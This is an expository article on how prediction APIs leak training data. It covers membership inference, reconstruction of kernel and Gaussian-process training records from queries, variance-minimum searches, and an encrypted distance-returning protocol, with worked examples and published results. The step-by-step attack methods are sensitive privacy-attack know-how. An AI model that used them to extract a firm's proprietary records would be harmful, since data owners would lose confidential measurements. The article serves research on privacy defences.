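# Training-data leakage through prediction APIs, and how far noise and obfuscation reduce it

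## What does a prediction service send back, and who could learn from it?

Training-data leakage occurs when a machine-learning model's outputs reveal information about the examples used to train it. A company trains such a model by fitting a formula to records, each of which pairs an input (such as a description of a molecule) with a target (the molecule's measured effect). The company can keep the records and the formula on its own servers and still let outsiders use the model through a prediction API, an interface that accepts an input and returns the model's output. An input and its output together make up a query. The outputs depend on the training records, so a client who collects enough outputs can sometimes infer information about those records. How much the client can learn depends on the type of model, what each output contains, and how the provider obscures it. Providers can add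 random noise, mix made-up records with the real ones, or use a method with a proven limit on leakage, such as differential privacy, which guarantees that changing one training record barely changes the probability of any output.

### The provider and the client

*Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues, 2016) reports that by 2016 Amazon, Google, Microsoft and a smaller firm, BigML, all ran services on which a customer could upload a dataset, train a model and open it to queries. Google and BigML also let the model's owner charge other users, and Google set a minimum price of 50 cents per thousand queries. The firm that owns the data may therefore differ from the firm that runs the servers, but "provider" covers both here because they are on the same side of the interface. *Private Prediction via PAC Privacy* (Zhu, Sridhar and Devadas, 2026) describes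 modern models as increasingly deployed behind APIs that expose predictions but not fitted parameters.

The client may be a paying customer, a research partner, or a competitor with an account, and it can be a threat without breaking any rules. Cryptographers call a client "honest-but-curious" if it follows the protocol exactly but tries to learn from everything it receives.

Drug discovery shows why a provider would want such clients. Laboratory measurements on molecules are slow and expensive, so firms guard them. A model that predicts those measurements is useful to many other firms, and outside use helps to test and refine it, as Krüger, Östman and colleagues (2024) explain in *Publishing Neural Networks in Drug Discovery Might Compromise Training Data Privacy*. Selling predictions seems to let a firm earn money from its data without giving the data up. For example, Sigma-Aldrich's product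 page *AIDDISON™ AI-Powered Drug Discovery* advertises a web-based design tool for medicinal chemists, with models trained on proprietary assay data from the pharmaceutical industry.

Eli Lilly, for example, estimates in *Lilly launches TuneLab platform* (2025) that the data behind the platform's first set of models cost over $1 billion to obtain. The data cover hundreds of thousands of molecules. Selected biotech firms get access to the models and contribute training data in return. Benchling (2026), a laboratory-software company, has since announced that TuneLab will reach its customer base of more than 1,300 biotech firms. Buntz (2025), in *Lilly launches TuneLab, sharing AI drug-discovery models with biotechs*, reports that partners run the models on their own infrastructure. They may therefore see more of a model than clients of a hosted prediction API do.

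If a molecule appears in a firm's training data, the firm is probably working on it. Krüger and colleagues point out that knowing this could give a competitor a strategic advantage, even without the measurements.

### What an answer can contain

A client that submits one molecule, or one piece of text, might receive any of the following:

- a label, such as "crosses the blood-brain barrier";
- confidence scores, meaning a probability for each class. All four of the big services that Tramèr and colleagues attacked or surveyed in 2016 (Amazon, Google, Microsoft and BigML) returned these at high precision;
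- a number, such as a predicted potency;
- a variance alongside that number, which expresses how uncertain the prediction is;
- generated text, if the model is a language model;
- intermediate values from a calculation that the two parties share. Fenner and Pyzer-Knapp (2020), in *Privacy-Preserving Gaussian Process Regression*, designed a protocol of this kind with homomorphic encryption, which lets a server compute on data it cannot read, and in its basic form the client receives the distance from its own molecule to every training record.

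Some predictions can carry much more information than others. A choice between two labels conveys at most one bit, while a probability with six decimal places can convey up to about twenty. Encryption does not lower these limits, because it hides the client's molecule from the provider but does not restrict what the client can infer from the decrypted answer.

### Membership, reconstruction and copying

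Membership inference means deciding whether a given record, which the attacker already holds, was in the training set. Researchers usually set this up as a game. In the version that Zhu and colleagues use, each candidate record has a 50% chance of entering the training set, so blind guessing succeeds half the time and anything above that measures leakage. Krüger and colleagues ran a related test on a neural network that predicts whether molecules cross the blood-brain barrier. In one representative run, they identified 23 of its 859 training molecules with no false alarms, where chance would have given them 2. They already had the structures of those 23 molecules and learned only that the molecules were in the training set. For a patient in a study of a rare disease, membership itself may be the sensitive fact, as NIST (2025), the US standards institute, notes in its guide to attacks on machine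 learning.

Reconstruction means recovering training records that the attacker did not already have. It is the more serious harm for a drug company, because the attacker obtains a list of its molecules. An attack called model inversion searches for an input that the model assigns strongly to one class. On a face recogniser, it can produce a recognisable face. NIST does not count this as direct reconstruction of the training data, because the result is a typical member of the class rather than a particular training example.

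In model extraction, the attacker instead wants a copy of the model that gives the same answers, perhaps to stop paying for queries. The copy need not contain any training records. Logistic regression, a simple classifier, has one fitted number for each of its d input features plus one more, and Tramèr and colleagues showed that d + 1 well-chosen queries to a service that returns confidence scores are enough to solve for all of them. Their attacks on such models took 41 queries on average. The number of queries needed does not depend on how many records the provider trained on, which suggests that the attacker does not obtain the individual records.

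The three attacks can still overlap. An attacker who can list every plausible record can reconstruct training data by running a reliable membership test on each one. If a model's formula includes its training records, an attacker who copies the model exactly also obtains those records.

### What the attacker knows at the start

Most of the attacks relevant here need only black-box access, the ability to query a model without seeing its parameters or its data. An attacker with this access still knows the input format, which a provider must publish for anyone to use the service. In 2016 BigML also supplied the range, mean and standard deviation of each feature in the training data, while Google did not even name the training algorithm it used.

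Analyses of kernel methods, the family of models described below, often assume that the attacker also knows the type of model and its kernel. This assumption favors the attacker, but it is plausible. Tramèr and colleagues observe that only a few kernels are used in practice, so an attacker could try each one. In Fenner and Pyzer-Knapp's protocol, the client has to know the kernel because it applies the kernel itself.

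The attacker does not know the training inputs, their targets, how many there are, or the weights the model gives them. Attacks on neural networks often also assume that the attacker has other data resembling the training set. Krüger and colleagues think this is realistic in drug discovery, where public datasets exist for many tasks and rival firms have their own.

### Models that keep their records

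A kernel method predicts by comparing. The kernel, written k(x, x′), is a function that scores how similar two inputs are. To predict for a new input x, the model scores x against each of its n stored training inputs x₁ to xₙ, multiplies each score by a weight, and adds up:

f(x) = α₁k(x, x₁) + α₂k(x, x₂) + … + αₙk(x, xₙ)

The weights α₁ to αₙ come out of training. A common choice of kernel is the squared exponential:

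k(x, x′) = exp(−d² / 2l²)

Here d is the distance between the two inputs and l is the lengthscale, which sets how quickly similarity falls off with distance. Identical inputs score 1, inputs one lengthscale apart score 0.61, and inputs three lengthscales apart score 0.01.

Chemists often describe a molecule by a row of yes/no features, each recording whether some structural pattern is present. The natural distance between two such rows is the Hamming distance, the number of positions in which they differ. Fenner and Pyzer-Knapp worked with rows of 167 features, but this example uses six. Suppose a company holds three molecules, A = 110010, B = 011000 and C = 101111, and has measured how strongly each blocks some enzyme relative to a reference compound. The invented targets are 2 for A, −1 for B and 1 for C, and the lengthscale is 2.

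A and B differ in three positions, A and C in four, B and C in five, which gives similarities of 0.325, 0.135 and 0.044. If the model is to reproduce its own training targets exactly, the weights must satisfy three equations:

α_A + 0.325 α_B + 0.135 α_C = 2

0.325 α_A + α_B + 0.044 α_C = −1

0.135 α_A + 0.044 α_B + α_C = 1

The solution is in the table, together with the calculation for a client who submits the molecule 110000.

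| Record | Weight | Distance to 110000 | Similarity | Weight × similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = 110010 | 2.498 | 1 | 0.8825 | 2.204 |
| B = 011000 | −1.844 | 2 | 0.6065 | −1.118 |
| C = 101111 | 0.743 | 5 | 0.0439 | 0.033 |

The last column adds up to 1.119, and the client receives only that number. It lies between the targets of A and B, the two molecules nearest to the query, and C hardly affects it.

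A client could submit all 64 possible inputs to a model with six features, but with 167 features there are about 10⁵⁰, so an attacker who wants the records needs a better method than trying every input. Even a perfectly recovered row of features may not identify a molecule, because different structures can share the same row.

A Gaussian process is a kernel method that returns a variance as well as a prediction. The formal definition, in *Regression*, the second chapter of Rasmussen and Williams's textbook on Gaussian processes, is a collection of random variables of which any finite number have a joint Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution. In practice this means treating the unknown function's values at different inputs as random quantities that vary together, with the kernel setting how closely. Inputs that score as similar should have similar values. Fixing the values already measured then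 narrows the range of what the function can be elsewhere. For a query input q, and measurements without error, the result is

mean = sᵀK⁻¹y

variance = k(q, q) − sᵀK⁻¹s

Here s is the column of similarities between q and each training input, and sᵀ is that column written as a row. K is the n × n table of similarities among the training inputs, K⁻¹ is its matrix inverse, and y is the column of targets. k(q, q) is the similarity of the query to itself, which is 1 for the squared exponential kernel. K⁻¹y is the list of weights α, so the mean is the earlier weighted sum, written more compactly. If the measurements contain random error, the textbook's version adds the variance of that error to each diagonal entry of K.

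For the molecule 110000 the mean is again 1.119 and the variance comes to 0.10, on a scale where 1 is the uncertainty before any data. At A, B and C themselves it is exactly 0. The targets y do not appear in the variance formula at all, so the variance depends only on where the training inputs lie. (The squared exponential kernel on Hamming distances can misbehave and produce a negative variance when records sit very close together. With these three records that happens for none of the 64 inputs.)

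A neural network multiplies the input by fitted numbers, passes the results through a simple nonlinear function, and repeats this over several layers. If the provider deleted every training record after training, the network would still answer as before, but a kernel method would stop working because its formula needs the stored inputs or, in some variants, a subset of them.

A neural network can leak training data even though its formula contains no records, because training leaves traces of individual examples in the fitted numbers. NIST partly attributes the success of reconstruction attacks on networks to this memorisation. The extent varies with the model and the data. In experiments by Krüger and colleagues, networks trained on smaller datasets leaked more, and molecules from the rarer class, which in drug screening is often the few compounds that work, were easier to identify.

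## How can a kernel model's predictions reveal the records it was trained on?

A kernel method computes each prediction from its stored training inputs, so each prediction gives the client an equation in which those inputs are unknowns. The client knows its query and the prediction, and most analyses assume it also knows the kernel. With enough predictions, there may be only one set of records that fits them all.

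### One record, then two

Suppose a model has one input feature, the squared exponential kernel with a lengthscale of 1, and a single record at x₁ with weight α:

f(x) = α exp(−(x − x₁)² / 2)

There are two unknowns, so the client asks for predictions at 0 and at 1. Dividing one answer by the other cancels α and leaves

x₁ = ½ + ln(f(1) / f(0))

If the answers are 0.406 and 1.820, their ratio is 4.48 and the natural logarithm of that is 1.5, which puts the record at 2. Substituting this position back gives a weight of 3.

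A model with two records has four unknowns. Put the records at 1 and 2, with weights 2 and −1. A client that asks for predictions at 0, 1, 2 and 3 receives 1.078, 1.393, 0.213 and −0.336. Multiplying the answer at each x by exp(x²/2) turns these into 1.078, 2.297, 1.574 and −30.233, which have a simpler form:

g(x) = A₁r₁ˣ + A₂r₂ˣ, where r₁ = exp(x₁) and r₂ = exp(x₂)

Any sequence of this form obeys g(x + 2) = s·g(x + 1) − p·g(x), where s is the sum of r₁ and r₂ and p is their product. The four numbers therefore supply two linear equations:

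1.574 = 2.297s − 1.078p

−30.233 = 1.574s − 2.297p

With unrounded figures, the solution is s = 10.107 and p = 20.086. The two numbers with sum s and product p are 2.718 and 7.389. Their natural logarithms, 1 and 2, are the positions of the records.

The calculation is sensitive to the precision of the service's answers. If the service rounds them to two decimals, the same steps put the records at 0.99 and 2.02, close to their true values. But if the true records are at 1 and 1.2, the same rounding puts them at 0.88 and 1.73. Each record adds a bump to the prediction curve, and two bumps that overlap this much look almost like one, so a small error in the answers can cause a large error in the recovered records.

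Some kernels make the attack impossible. If the kernel is the product of the two inputs, then f(x) = (α₁x₁ + α₂x₂)x, and no number of queries reveals more than the value in the brackets. Wynne (2025), in *On Reconstructing Training Data From Bayesian Posteriors and Trained Models*, gives a similar example from ordinary linear regression. The points (0, 0) and (1, 1) produce the line f(x) = x, but so do (1, 1) and (2, 2), so nobody can tell from the line which pair the provider used. Wynne argues that researchers too often blame the attack when reconstruction fails, although the model may be the cause. The squared exponential kernel, by contrast, responds to enough features of a dataset to distinguish any two datasets.

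### Twenty handwritten digits

If a model was trained on n records of d features each and returns one number per answer, the attacker has to solve for nd feature values and n weights, or n(d + 1) unknowns in total. The algebra above does not extend to images with thousands of pixels, so attackers search numerically for records that fit the model's answers.

In 2016, Tramèr and colleagues recovered training records from the predictions of kernel logistic regression models. This type of classifier computes a kernel sum for each class, adds a constant, and converts the results into probabilities. No commercial service offered it at the time, so they trained their own models on 64-pixel images of handwritten digits, sorted into ten classes.

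One of their models stored 20 digits. The unknowns were:

- 20 × 64 = 1,280 pixel values;
- 20 × 10 = 200 weights, one for each stored digit and class;
- 10 constants, one for each class.

The attack had to solve for 1,490 unknowns. Each query returned ten probabilities, which gave ten equations, and the attack used 5,000 queries, or 50,000 equations. Tramèr and colleagues started from random pixels and adjusted all 1,490 numbers until the copy's probabilities agreed with the model's. They published five of the stored digits beside the nearest recovered ones, which clearly resemble them. They did not report how many of the 20 stored digits they recovered to a given standard.

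This attack assumed that the attacker knew how many digits the model stored. Guessing too high does no harm in principle, because a surplus record can take a weight of zero. To test a guess that was far too low, the researchers solved for only ten records in a model that stored all 1,257 training digits, using 10,000 equations in 750 unknowns. The recovered images looked like the average 3, the average 4, and so on.

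A copy with ten records cannot store 1,257 individual records, and using one typical image per class is a reasonable way to imitate the model. Even with a larger copy, 10,000 equations could not have determined every record, because the full problem has 93,028 unknowns. The result is closer to model inversion than to reconstruction.

### A general attack on kernel methods

In *Querying Kernel Methods Suffices for Reconstructing their Training Data*, Barzilai, Margalit and colleagues (2025) extended the idea to several kernel methods and proved conditions under which a model's answers determine its training records. They say they are the first, to their knowledge, to reconstruct training data from kernels with infinitely many underlying features, but Tramèr and colleagues had already used such a kernel, the squared exponential, which both groups call RBF.

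Their attack has three steps:

1. The attacker chooses a number of candidate records, n, and fills them with random values and random weights.
2. The attacker submits m inputs z₁ to zₘ, preferably resembling the training data, and stores the answers.
3. The attacker computes what the candidates would have predicted for the same inputs, measures the disagreement, and adjusts the candidates and their weights to reduce it. This step repeats many thousands of times.

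The measure of disagreement is the reconstruction loss, the average over all queries and all outputs of

(α̂₁k(z, x̂₁) + … + α̂ₙk(z, x̂ₙ) − f(z))²

The hats mark the attacker's guesses. Only step 2 involves the provider. The inputs need no labels, so the attacker can use any large collection of similar images.

The method applies whenever the prediction is a weighted kernel sum, however the provider set the weights. This includes kernel density estimation, which estimates how dense the data are at each point by placing an equal bump on every record. In a two-dimensional example with ten records, Barzilai and colleagues' search recovered all ten points and the width of the bumps, which they did not assume the attacker knew. A firm that published only a smooth density map of its data could therefore reveal the individual points.

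### Why only one set of records fits

A low loss would mean little if a completely different set of records could produce the same answers. Barzilai and colleagues rule this out for strictly positive definite kernels. For such a kernel, if K is the table of similarities among any list of distinct inputs, multiplying K by a list of numbers b gives all zeros only if every number in b is zero.

Suppose two kernel sums, each with distinct records and non-zero weights, agree at every input. Subtracting one from the other and combining terms that share a record gives a single kernel sum over all the records in either list, with new weights b. This sum equals zero everywhere, including at each of those records, so Kb = 0 and every weight in b is zero. If a record appeared in only one of the original sums, its entry in b would be its non-zero weight or minus that weight, which is a contradiction.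 Both sums therefore contain the same records with the same weights.

No client can query every possible input, but the main theorem shows that m > n(d + 2) random queries are enough if n, the number of candidate records, is at least the true number of records. With probability 1, any set of n candidates that reaches zero loss on those queries matches the model's predictions on every input and includes every training record. Any extra candidates either duplicate a real record or have zero weight.

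The proof rests on counting dimensions. A false set of n candidates has n(d + 1) adjustable numbers, and a list of m queries has md coordinates. For the false set to escape detection it must agree with the model at all m queries, which imposes m conditions. The combinations of a false set and a list of queries that fails to expose it therefore have dimension

n(d + 1) + md − m

If m is greater than n(d + 1), this is less than md. The lists of queries that fail to rule out some false set then have zero volume in the space of all possible lists, so a random draw has probability zero of producing one. The other n queries in the bound are for kernels such as the Laplace, exp(−γ × distance), which have a sharp peak where the smoothness argument fails. For 500 small color images, the bound is about 1.5 million queries, although the attack did well with a third of that.

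### What the theorem assumes

The attacker must know the kernel and receive exact answers. The theorem also applies only to candidates that minimise the loss, and it does not guarantee that a search will find them. Barzilai and colleagues leave open how hard that search is.

The theorem also requires queries from a continuous distribution, which excludes molecules described by yes/no features, although the same mechanism can work there. In the earlier example with three molecules and six features, a client could submit all 64 possible inputs and treat the weight of every possible molecule as an unknown. Given exact answers, the 64 linear equations have one solution, in which A, B and C have weights of 2.498, −1.844 and 0.743 and the other 61 possible molecules have weights of zero. With 167 features there would be far too many unknowns for this, and the theorem does not provide a way to search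 for likely molecules.

An attacker who recovers the inputs and weights of a kernel regression also obtains the targets. If the model reproduces its training targets exactly, submitting a recovered input returns its target. For a drug company, this would expose the measurements as well as the list of molecules.

### How well the attack worked

Barzilai and colleagues tested the attack on models trained on 500 images. The images came from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color photographs in ten classes, and celebA, a set of celebrity faces. Each CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers. For CIFAR-10 they submitted 500,000 queries, drawing on generated images that resemble the real ones. The search took about 11 hours on one graphics processor.

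They counted a training image as matched if it and some reconstruction were each other's nearest neighbors. This test is lenient because even a poor reconstruction has a nearest training image. They also reported how many of the matches had a structural dissimilarity (0 means identical) below 0.3, a threshold that earlier researchers used for good reconstructions.

| Attacked model | Images | Matched | Matched with dissimilarity below 0.3 |
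|---|---|---|---|
| Regression, Laplace kernel | CIFAR-10 | 81.2% | 77.0% |
| Same, with 700 candidates | CIFAR-10 | 96.6% | 96.6% |
| Regression, RBF kernel | CIFAR-10 | 67.8% | 62.2% |
| Regression, cubic polynomial kernel | CIFAR-10 | 26.0% | 24.2% |
| Regression, neural tangent kernel | CIFAR-10 | 23.2% | 4.6% |
| Regression, Laplace kernel | celebA | 81.2% | 57.0% |
| Regression, RBF kernel | celebA | 57.4% | 40.4% |
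| Support vector machine, Laplace kernel | celebA | 25.0% | 1.8% |
| Support vector machine, RBF kernel | celebA | 50.8% | 3.4% |

With the Laplace kernel, the attacker recovered most of the dataset by either measure. The results improved when the number of candidates rose from 500 to 700, which suggests that some candidates had got stuck during the search and that extra ones gave it more chances to find each record. If the answers had contained too little information, the results should have become worse, because the extra candidates added unknowns but no new answers.

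Support vector machines are classifiers trained to separate the classes by as wide a margin as possible. On celebA, attacks on them produced very few good reconstructions. But Barzilai and colleagues found no clear difference between support vector machines and regression on CIFAR-10, so the celebA figures are not strong evidence that choosing a support vector machine protects the data.

The neural tangent kernel is a formula derived from the behavior of very wide neural networks. In the version used, doubling a record and halving its weight leaves every prediction unchanged. The predictions can therefore reveal an image's pattern but not its overall scale, unless the attacker knows that all the records have the same length. This may partly explain the low score. The theorem also doesn't cover the cubic kernel, because five records on a straight line are enough to keep it from being strictly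 positive definite.

Barzilai and colleagues also adapted an older attack that uses a model's parameters and ran it on an approximation of the RBF model. This attack matched 46.2% of the CIFAR-10 images, while their own attack, which used only queries, matched 67.8%. The older attack was not designed for this kernel, so the comparison is imperfect, but it suggests that hiding a kernel model's parameters offers little protection against an attacker who can query the model freely.

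### Kernel width and the ridge penalty

The lengthscale affects how easily an attacker can separate the records. If it is very long, each record contributes nearly the same amount to every prediction, so the records are hard to separate, like those at 1 and 1.2. If it is very short, a record affects only queries very close to it, and most predictions are close to zero. Barzilai and colleagues varied γ in the Laplace kernel from 0.01 to 0.3, where a larger γ means a shorter lengthscale, and found that reconstructions were worse at both ends of the range than in the middle.

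A provider could try to exploit this by choosing an extreme value, but a model that treats all molecules as alike, or that can't predict anything about molecules it wasn't trained on, would predict too badly to be worth selling.

Another setting that might seem protective is the ridge penalty, which discourages large weights so that the model does not fit every training target exactly. With N training records and a penalty λ, the weights become

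α = (K + NλI)⁻¹y

where I is the table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. Barzilai and colleagues report that their attack is relatively insensitive to λ, and they show reconstructions from Laplace models with λ = 10⁻⁵ and λ = 10⁻³. With 500 records, the larger value adds 0.5 to diagonal entries of 1, which is a substantial change. The formula explains why it does not help much: the penalty changes the weights, but the prediction is still a sum over the same stored records. An attacker who guesses λ can even use the recovered weights to work back to the targets.

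In a Gaussian process, the assumed variance of the measurement error enters the formula for the mean in the same way. Allowing for noisy measurements during training therefore adds no noise to the answers, and the service still returns an exact kernel sum.

Barzilai and colleagues report no experiments with noisy or rounded predictions. Tramèr and colleagues tested rounding, but on classifiers without a kernel. The closest theoretical result, in *A Sharp Transition in Data Reconstruction under Differential Privacy* (2026), concerns a linear model protected by noise and an attacker who already knows every record but one. Reconstructing the remaining record changes abruptly from impossible to possible once the privacy parameter ρ (larger values mean less noise) reaches roughly the number of features. This result does not establish how much noise would prevent a client from reconstructing records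 by sending thousands of queries to a kernel model.

### Do neural networks determine their training data too?

Most research on reconstruction from neural networks assumes that the attacker has the fitted parameters, which a prediction API hides. Even the parameters may not determine the data. Haim and colleagues published a well-known attack in 2022. It uses the fact that training pushes certain networks toward parameters that equal a weighted sum, with one term for each training record near the boundary between classes. The attacker searches for records that satisfy this equation.

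In *No Prior, No Leakage*, Refael, Smorodinsky and colleagues (2025) proved that many false sets of records satisfy the equation equally well. They studied networks whose units output zero for negative inputs and pass positive inputs through unchanged. As long as the same units stay active, such a network is linear, and the equation depends on the records only through totals, much as it did with the product kernel. An attacker can therefore replace one record with two that are shifted in opposite directions, or merge two similar records into one, and the equation still holds. If the real records leave some direction of the input space unused, as images do when their corners are always black, the false records can be arbitrarily far from the real ones.

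Their experiments agree with this. They trained a network on 500 artificial records at distance 1 from the origin and started the attack from guesses at various distances. The reconstructions got worse as the starting distance moved away from 1, but every run reached nearly the same loss, between 330 and 332, so an attacker could not have used the loss to tell which reconstructions were poor. In another test, they added a constant to every pixel before training, and the attack failed completely when the constant was large enough. They conclude that this attack needs prior knowledge of what the data look like.

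A squared exponential kernel does not allow this kind of substitution. With a lengthscale of 1, a record at 0 with weight 1 gives a prediction of 1 at 0, while two records at −1 and 1 with weight ½ each give 0.607, so a single query at 0 can tell them apart. Barzilai and colleagues' theorem does not require prior knowledge, because no false set of records can fit all the answers. Such knowledge can still help an attacker find the right records, and their main experiments used realistic images as queries.

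How much the equation reveals also depends on the network. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Data Reconstruction*, examined two-layer networks whose units raise their input to a fixed power. With power 1, the equation determines only a weighted sum of the records, and with power 2, only a table of their weighted products. From power 3 upward, it almost always determines the individual records near the boundary, provided that those records are linearly independent and have length 1, and that the network is wide enough. For power 3, the network needs at least d(d + 1)/2 units, which is 4.7 million for CIFAR-10.

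Iurada, Bombari and colleagues (2026), in *A Law of Data Reconstruction for Random Features (and Beyond)*, studied how many parameters a model needs before its training data can be reconstructed from them. A random-features model passes the input through a fixed layer of random units and fits only the p weights that combine their outputs. It can reproduce n training targets once p reaches about n, but they found that the training inputs can be reconstructed only when p exceeds dn, where d is the number of values in each input. In their main test, with 100 CIFAR-10 images, dn is 307,200. Reconstruction error fell only around that point, and with ten times as many parameters the recovered images looked the same as the originals. The same threshold appeared in small experiments with ordinary networks, where the attacker also knew the last layer's initial weights.

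Their proof covers only part of this. It assumes the attacker has more information than the fitted parameters contain, and it rules out duplicate reconstructions only for two records. Tansley, Makhlouf and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Techniques for Data Reconstruction, with Finite-Width Recovery Guarantees*, have since proved that the fitted parameters are enough if the model is sufficiently wide and the attacker solves the search problem exactly. However, the width they require is far above dn. It grows at least as fast as dn⁴, even if all the records have weights of equal size.

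The random-features result also helps explain why queries to kernel methods can reveal so much about the training data. If a client knows the random layer, each answer from a random-features model gives a linear equation in the model's p fitted weights. After p independent answers, the client can solve for all the weights, and further queries add no information. Iurada and colleagues suspect that the full dataset cannot be recovered this way if p is well below dn. As p goes to infinity, a random-features model becomes a kernel method, and this limit on what queries can reveal disappears. A client of a squared exponential or Laplace model can keep collecting new equations until it has enough to determine every record.

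## What more do uncertainty estimates and distances reveal?

An attacker who sees only a kernel model's predictions has to solve for all of its training records at once. The attack can be much easier when a service returns more than predictions. If the service also returns a Gaussian process's variance, the attacker can look for records one at a time. Fenner and Pyzer-Knapp's encrypted protocol returns distances, from which the attacker can work out every record with simple arithmetic.

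### The variance is lowest at the records

Suppose a Gaussian process has a single training record, x₁, and the squared exponential kernel. The table K then has one entry, k(x₁, x₁), which is 1. If the model assumes that its measurements contain random error with variance r², this entry becomes 1 + r². The column s also has one entry, k(x, x₁), so the variance at a query x is

var(x) = 1 − k(x, x₁)² / (1 + r²)

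The similarity is highest, at 1, when x is the record itself, so the variance is lowest there, at r²/(1 + r²). The variance rises towards 1 as the query moves away. Its minimum is 0.09 if r² is 0.1, and 0.5 if r² is 1. A larger r² makes the dip shallower but doesn't move it.

With only one record, the client can skip the search. The square of the kernel is exp(−d²/l²), so the formula rearranges to

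d² = −l² ln((1 + r²)(1 − var(x)))

A client who knows l and r² can use each variance to calculate the distance from the query to the record, and a few such distances determine the record's position.

With several records, the size of r² matters more. If it is zero, the variance is exactly 0 at every record and positive everywhere else. If it is above zero, the dips around neighboring records can merge. For example, with records at 0 and 1, a lengthscale of 1 and r² = 0.5, the variance is 0.30 at each record but 0.26 halfway between them. The midpoint is the only minimum, so an attacker who assumed that minima mark records would infer a single record there and miss both real ones.

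The formula for the variance does not contain the targets, so the variance can reveal records even if the predicted values reveal nothing. *Differential Privacy of Gaussian Process Posterior Sampling* (Maciazek, 2026) also treats the variance as a separate source of leakage.

### Searching for the minima

Fenner and Pyzer-Knapp describe how a client could use this. The client starts from some input, moves step by step towards lower variance until it reaches a minimum, and then starts again elsewhere. With k searches of t steps each, the client requests kt predictions and finds at most k records. A hundred searches of 50 steps would take 5,000 predictions and might find far fewer than a hundred records, because several searches can end at the same one.

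This count treats each step as one prediction, which understates the number of queries an attacker needs. Gradient descent uses the slope of the variance, but the service returns only its value, and estimating the slope takes roughly one extra query per feature. With yes/no features there is no slope, so the attacker can instead flip each feature in turn and keep the flip that lowers the variance most. Each step on a molecule with 167 features then takes 167 queries.

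The three molecules from the earlier example (A = 110010, B = 011000 and C = 101111, with a lengthscale of 2 and no noise term) show how this works. A search from 000000 starts at a variance of 0.61. The best of the six flips leads to 010000, where the variance is 0.10. Flipping the third feature then leads to 011000, where the variance is 0, so the client has found B in at most 13 queries. A second search, from 111111, reaches C after a single flip.

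Both searches missed record A, but an attacker who knows the kernel can use the variance to check for missing records. If B and C were the only records, the variance at 010000 would be 0.22. The service returned 0.10, so at least one record is missing. The check would fail to detect only records too far from every query to affect the rounded answers. Fenner and Pyzer-Knapp argue that an attacker can never be sure of having found every record, because the attacker cannot know how many there are. This is true of an attacker who relies on the search alone.

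Distance is also the main obstacle to the search. For the molecules in Fenner and Pyzer-Knapp's experiments, the best-fitting lengthscale was 11.03. At that lengthscale, if the service reports six decimals, a single record lowers the reported variance only for queries that differ from it in about 41 positions or fewer. A random row of 167 features would differ from it in about 83 positions. At that distance the variance, to 24 decimal places, is 1, so it can't guide the search. An attacker would do better to start from real molecules, which are more likely to resemble the firm's own.

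### Does the record itself leak the most?

Ye, Borovykh and colleagues (2023), in *Leave-One-Out Distinguishability in Machine Learning*, asked which query reveals the most about a given record. They compared the answers of a model trained with the record to those of one trained without it. For a Gaussian process, each answer is a bell curve with a mean and a variance. They measured leakage as the KL divergence between the two models' curves, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ.

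They proved that this leakage has zero slope at the record itself under two conditions. Every training input must have a similarity of 1 with itself, and the similarity between two inputs must have zero slope where the inputs coincide. The squared exponential kernel meets both conditions. A smooth maximum must have zero slope, but so must a smooth minimum, and the theorem does not establish whether the leakage has either at the record.

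For a Gaussian process with a fixed kernel, adding a measurement at a record changes the answer at that record at least as much as the answer to any other query. A short argument that is not in the paper shows this. The measurement changes other answers only through what it implies about the function's value at the record, so its effect on them is a weaker version of its effect at the record.

This also gives a way around merged dips. In the example with records at 0 and 1, an attacker who already knew about the record at 0 could compute the variance that record would produce alone and divide the reported variance by it. The ratio is lowest at exactly 1, where the other record is.

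In experiments with photographs of cars and planes, Ye and colleagues searched for the query that leaked the most and generally found a recognisable copy of the missing photograph. Some searches stopped at a query that leaked much less, though even these queries resembled the photograph. The researchers also shifted each of 70 photographs along a random direction. For Gaussian processes, leakage was always highest with no shift, and for ordinary neural networks it was highest close to that point. However, they found that if the provider rescales the inputs using statistics of the training data, another query can leak more than querying the record itself.

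The attacker in these experiments has a large advantage. In the basic version, it knows every record but one and can compare models trained with and without the missing record. The results show where the information is, but a client who starts with no records would find it harder to locate.

### Membership inference on Gaussian processes

A client who already has a candidate record has an easier task. If a Gaussian process regression has no noise term, the client can test membership with one query, because the variance is 0 for a training record and positive for any other. With a noise term, or in a classifier, the answer is less clear.

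Grosse, Smith and Backes (2018), in *Killing Four Birds with one Gaussian Process*, tested membership inference on Gaussian process classifiers. Their eight tasks included detecting malware, spam and forged banknotes, and distinguishing between pairs of digits in images. For each task they trained two models, one with a short lengthscale and one with a long one, chosen to give similar accuracy.

The researchers assumed that an attacker already knew whether the provider had trained on each of a large share of the records. The attacker used these records to train a random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, to recognise training records from the predicted value, the variance or both. The researchers then tested the classifier on 50 other records.

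The attack never worked on the banknote or spam data. On the other datasets, it usually worked better against models with short lengthscales, which also overfitted slightly. It worked well on photographs of house numbers, but the training and test photographs differed in ways the model could detect, so the attacker may have been recognising which collection a photograph came from.

On the two malware datasets, by contrast, the attack succeeded against the long lengthscale, and the short one gave better protection. Grosse and colleagues suspected this was because the data have many features that are mostly zero. When they switched to a version of the model designed for sparse data, the attack's success fell close to chance in most settings. Molecules described by long rows of yes/no features are more like these datasets than like photographs, so a drug company should not assume that a long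 lengthscale will protect it.

Grosse and colleagues conclude that a properly configured Gaussian process can resist membership inference. However, their attacker used a fairly weak method, despite knowing a lot about the data. The random forest judged each candidate only from the model's output for that candidate, without using the formula that produces the output. Long lengthscales usually protected the records, but they also made the lengthscale itself easier to estimate, which would help an attacker who solves for the records from the model's outputs.

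### An encrypted service that returns distances

Homomorphic encryption hides the client's molecule from the provider, but the scheme Fenner and Pyzer-Knapp used supports only addition and multiplication, so the server can compute only polynomials. The squared exponential kernel falls to zero as distance grows, while any non-constant polynomial eventually grows without limit. Approximating the kernel accurately therefore requires a high-degree polynomial, which makes encrypted calculations much slower.

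They avoided the problem by leaving the kernel to the client. One prediction works like this:

1. The client encrypts the features of its molecule and sends them to the server.
2. The server computes the distance from this molecule to each of its n training records, without decrypting anything, and returns the n encrypted distances.
3. The client decrypts the distances, applies the kernel to each, and sends back the resulting column of similarities, s, in encrypted form.
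4. The server computes sᵀK⁻¹y and sᵀK⁻¹s and returns both, still encrypted. It has already worked out K⁻¹ in the ordinary way, since this depends only on its own data.
5. The client decrypts the two numbers. The first is the predicted value, and subtracting the second from k(q, q) gives the variance.

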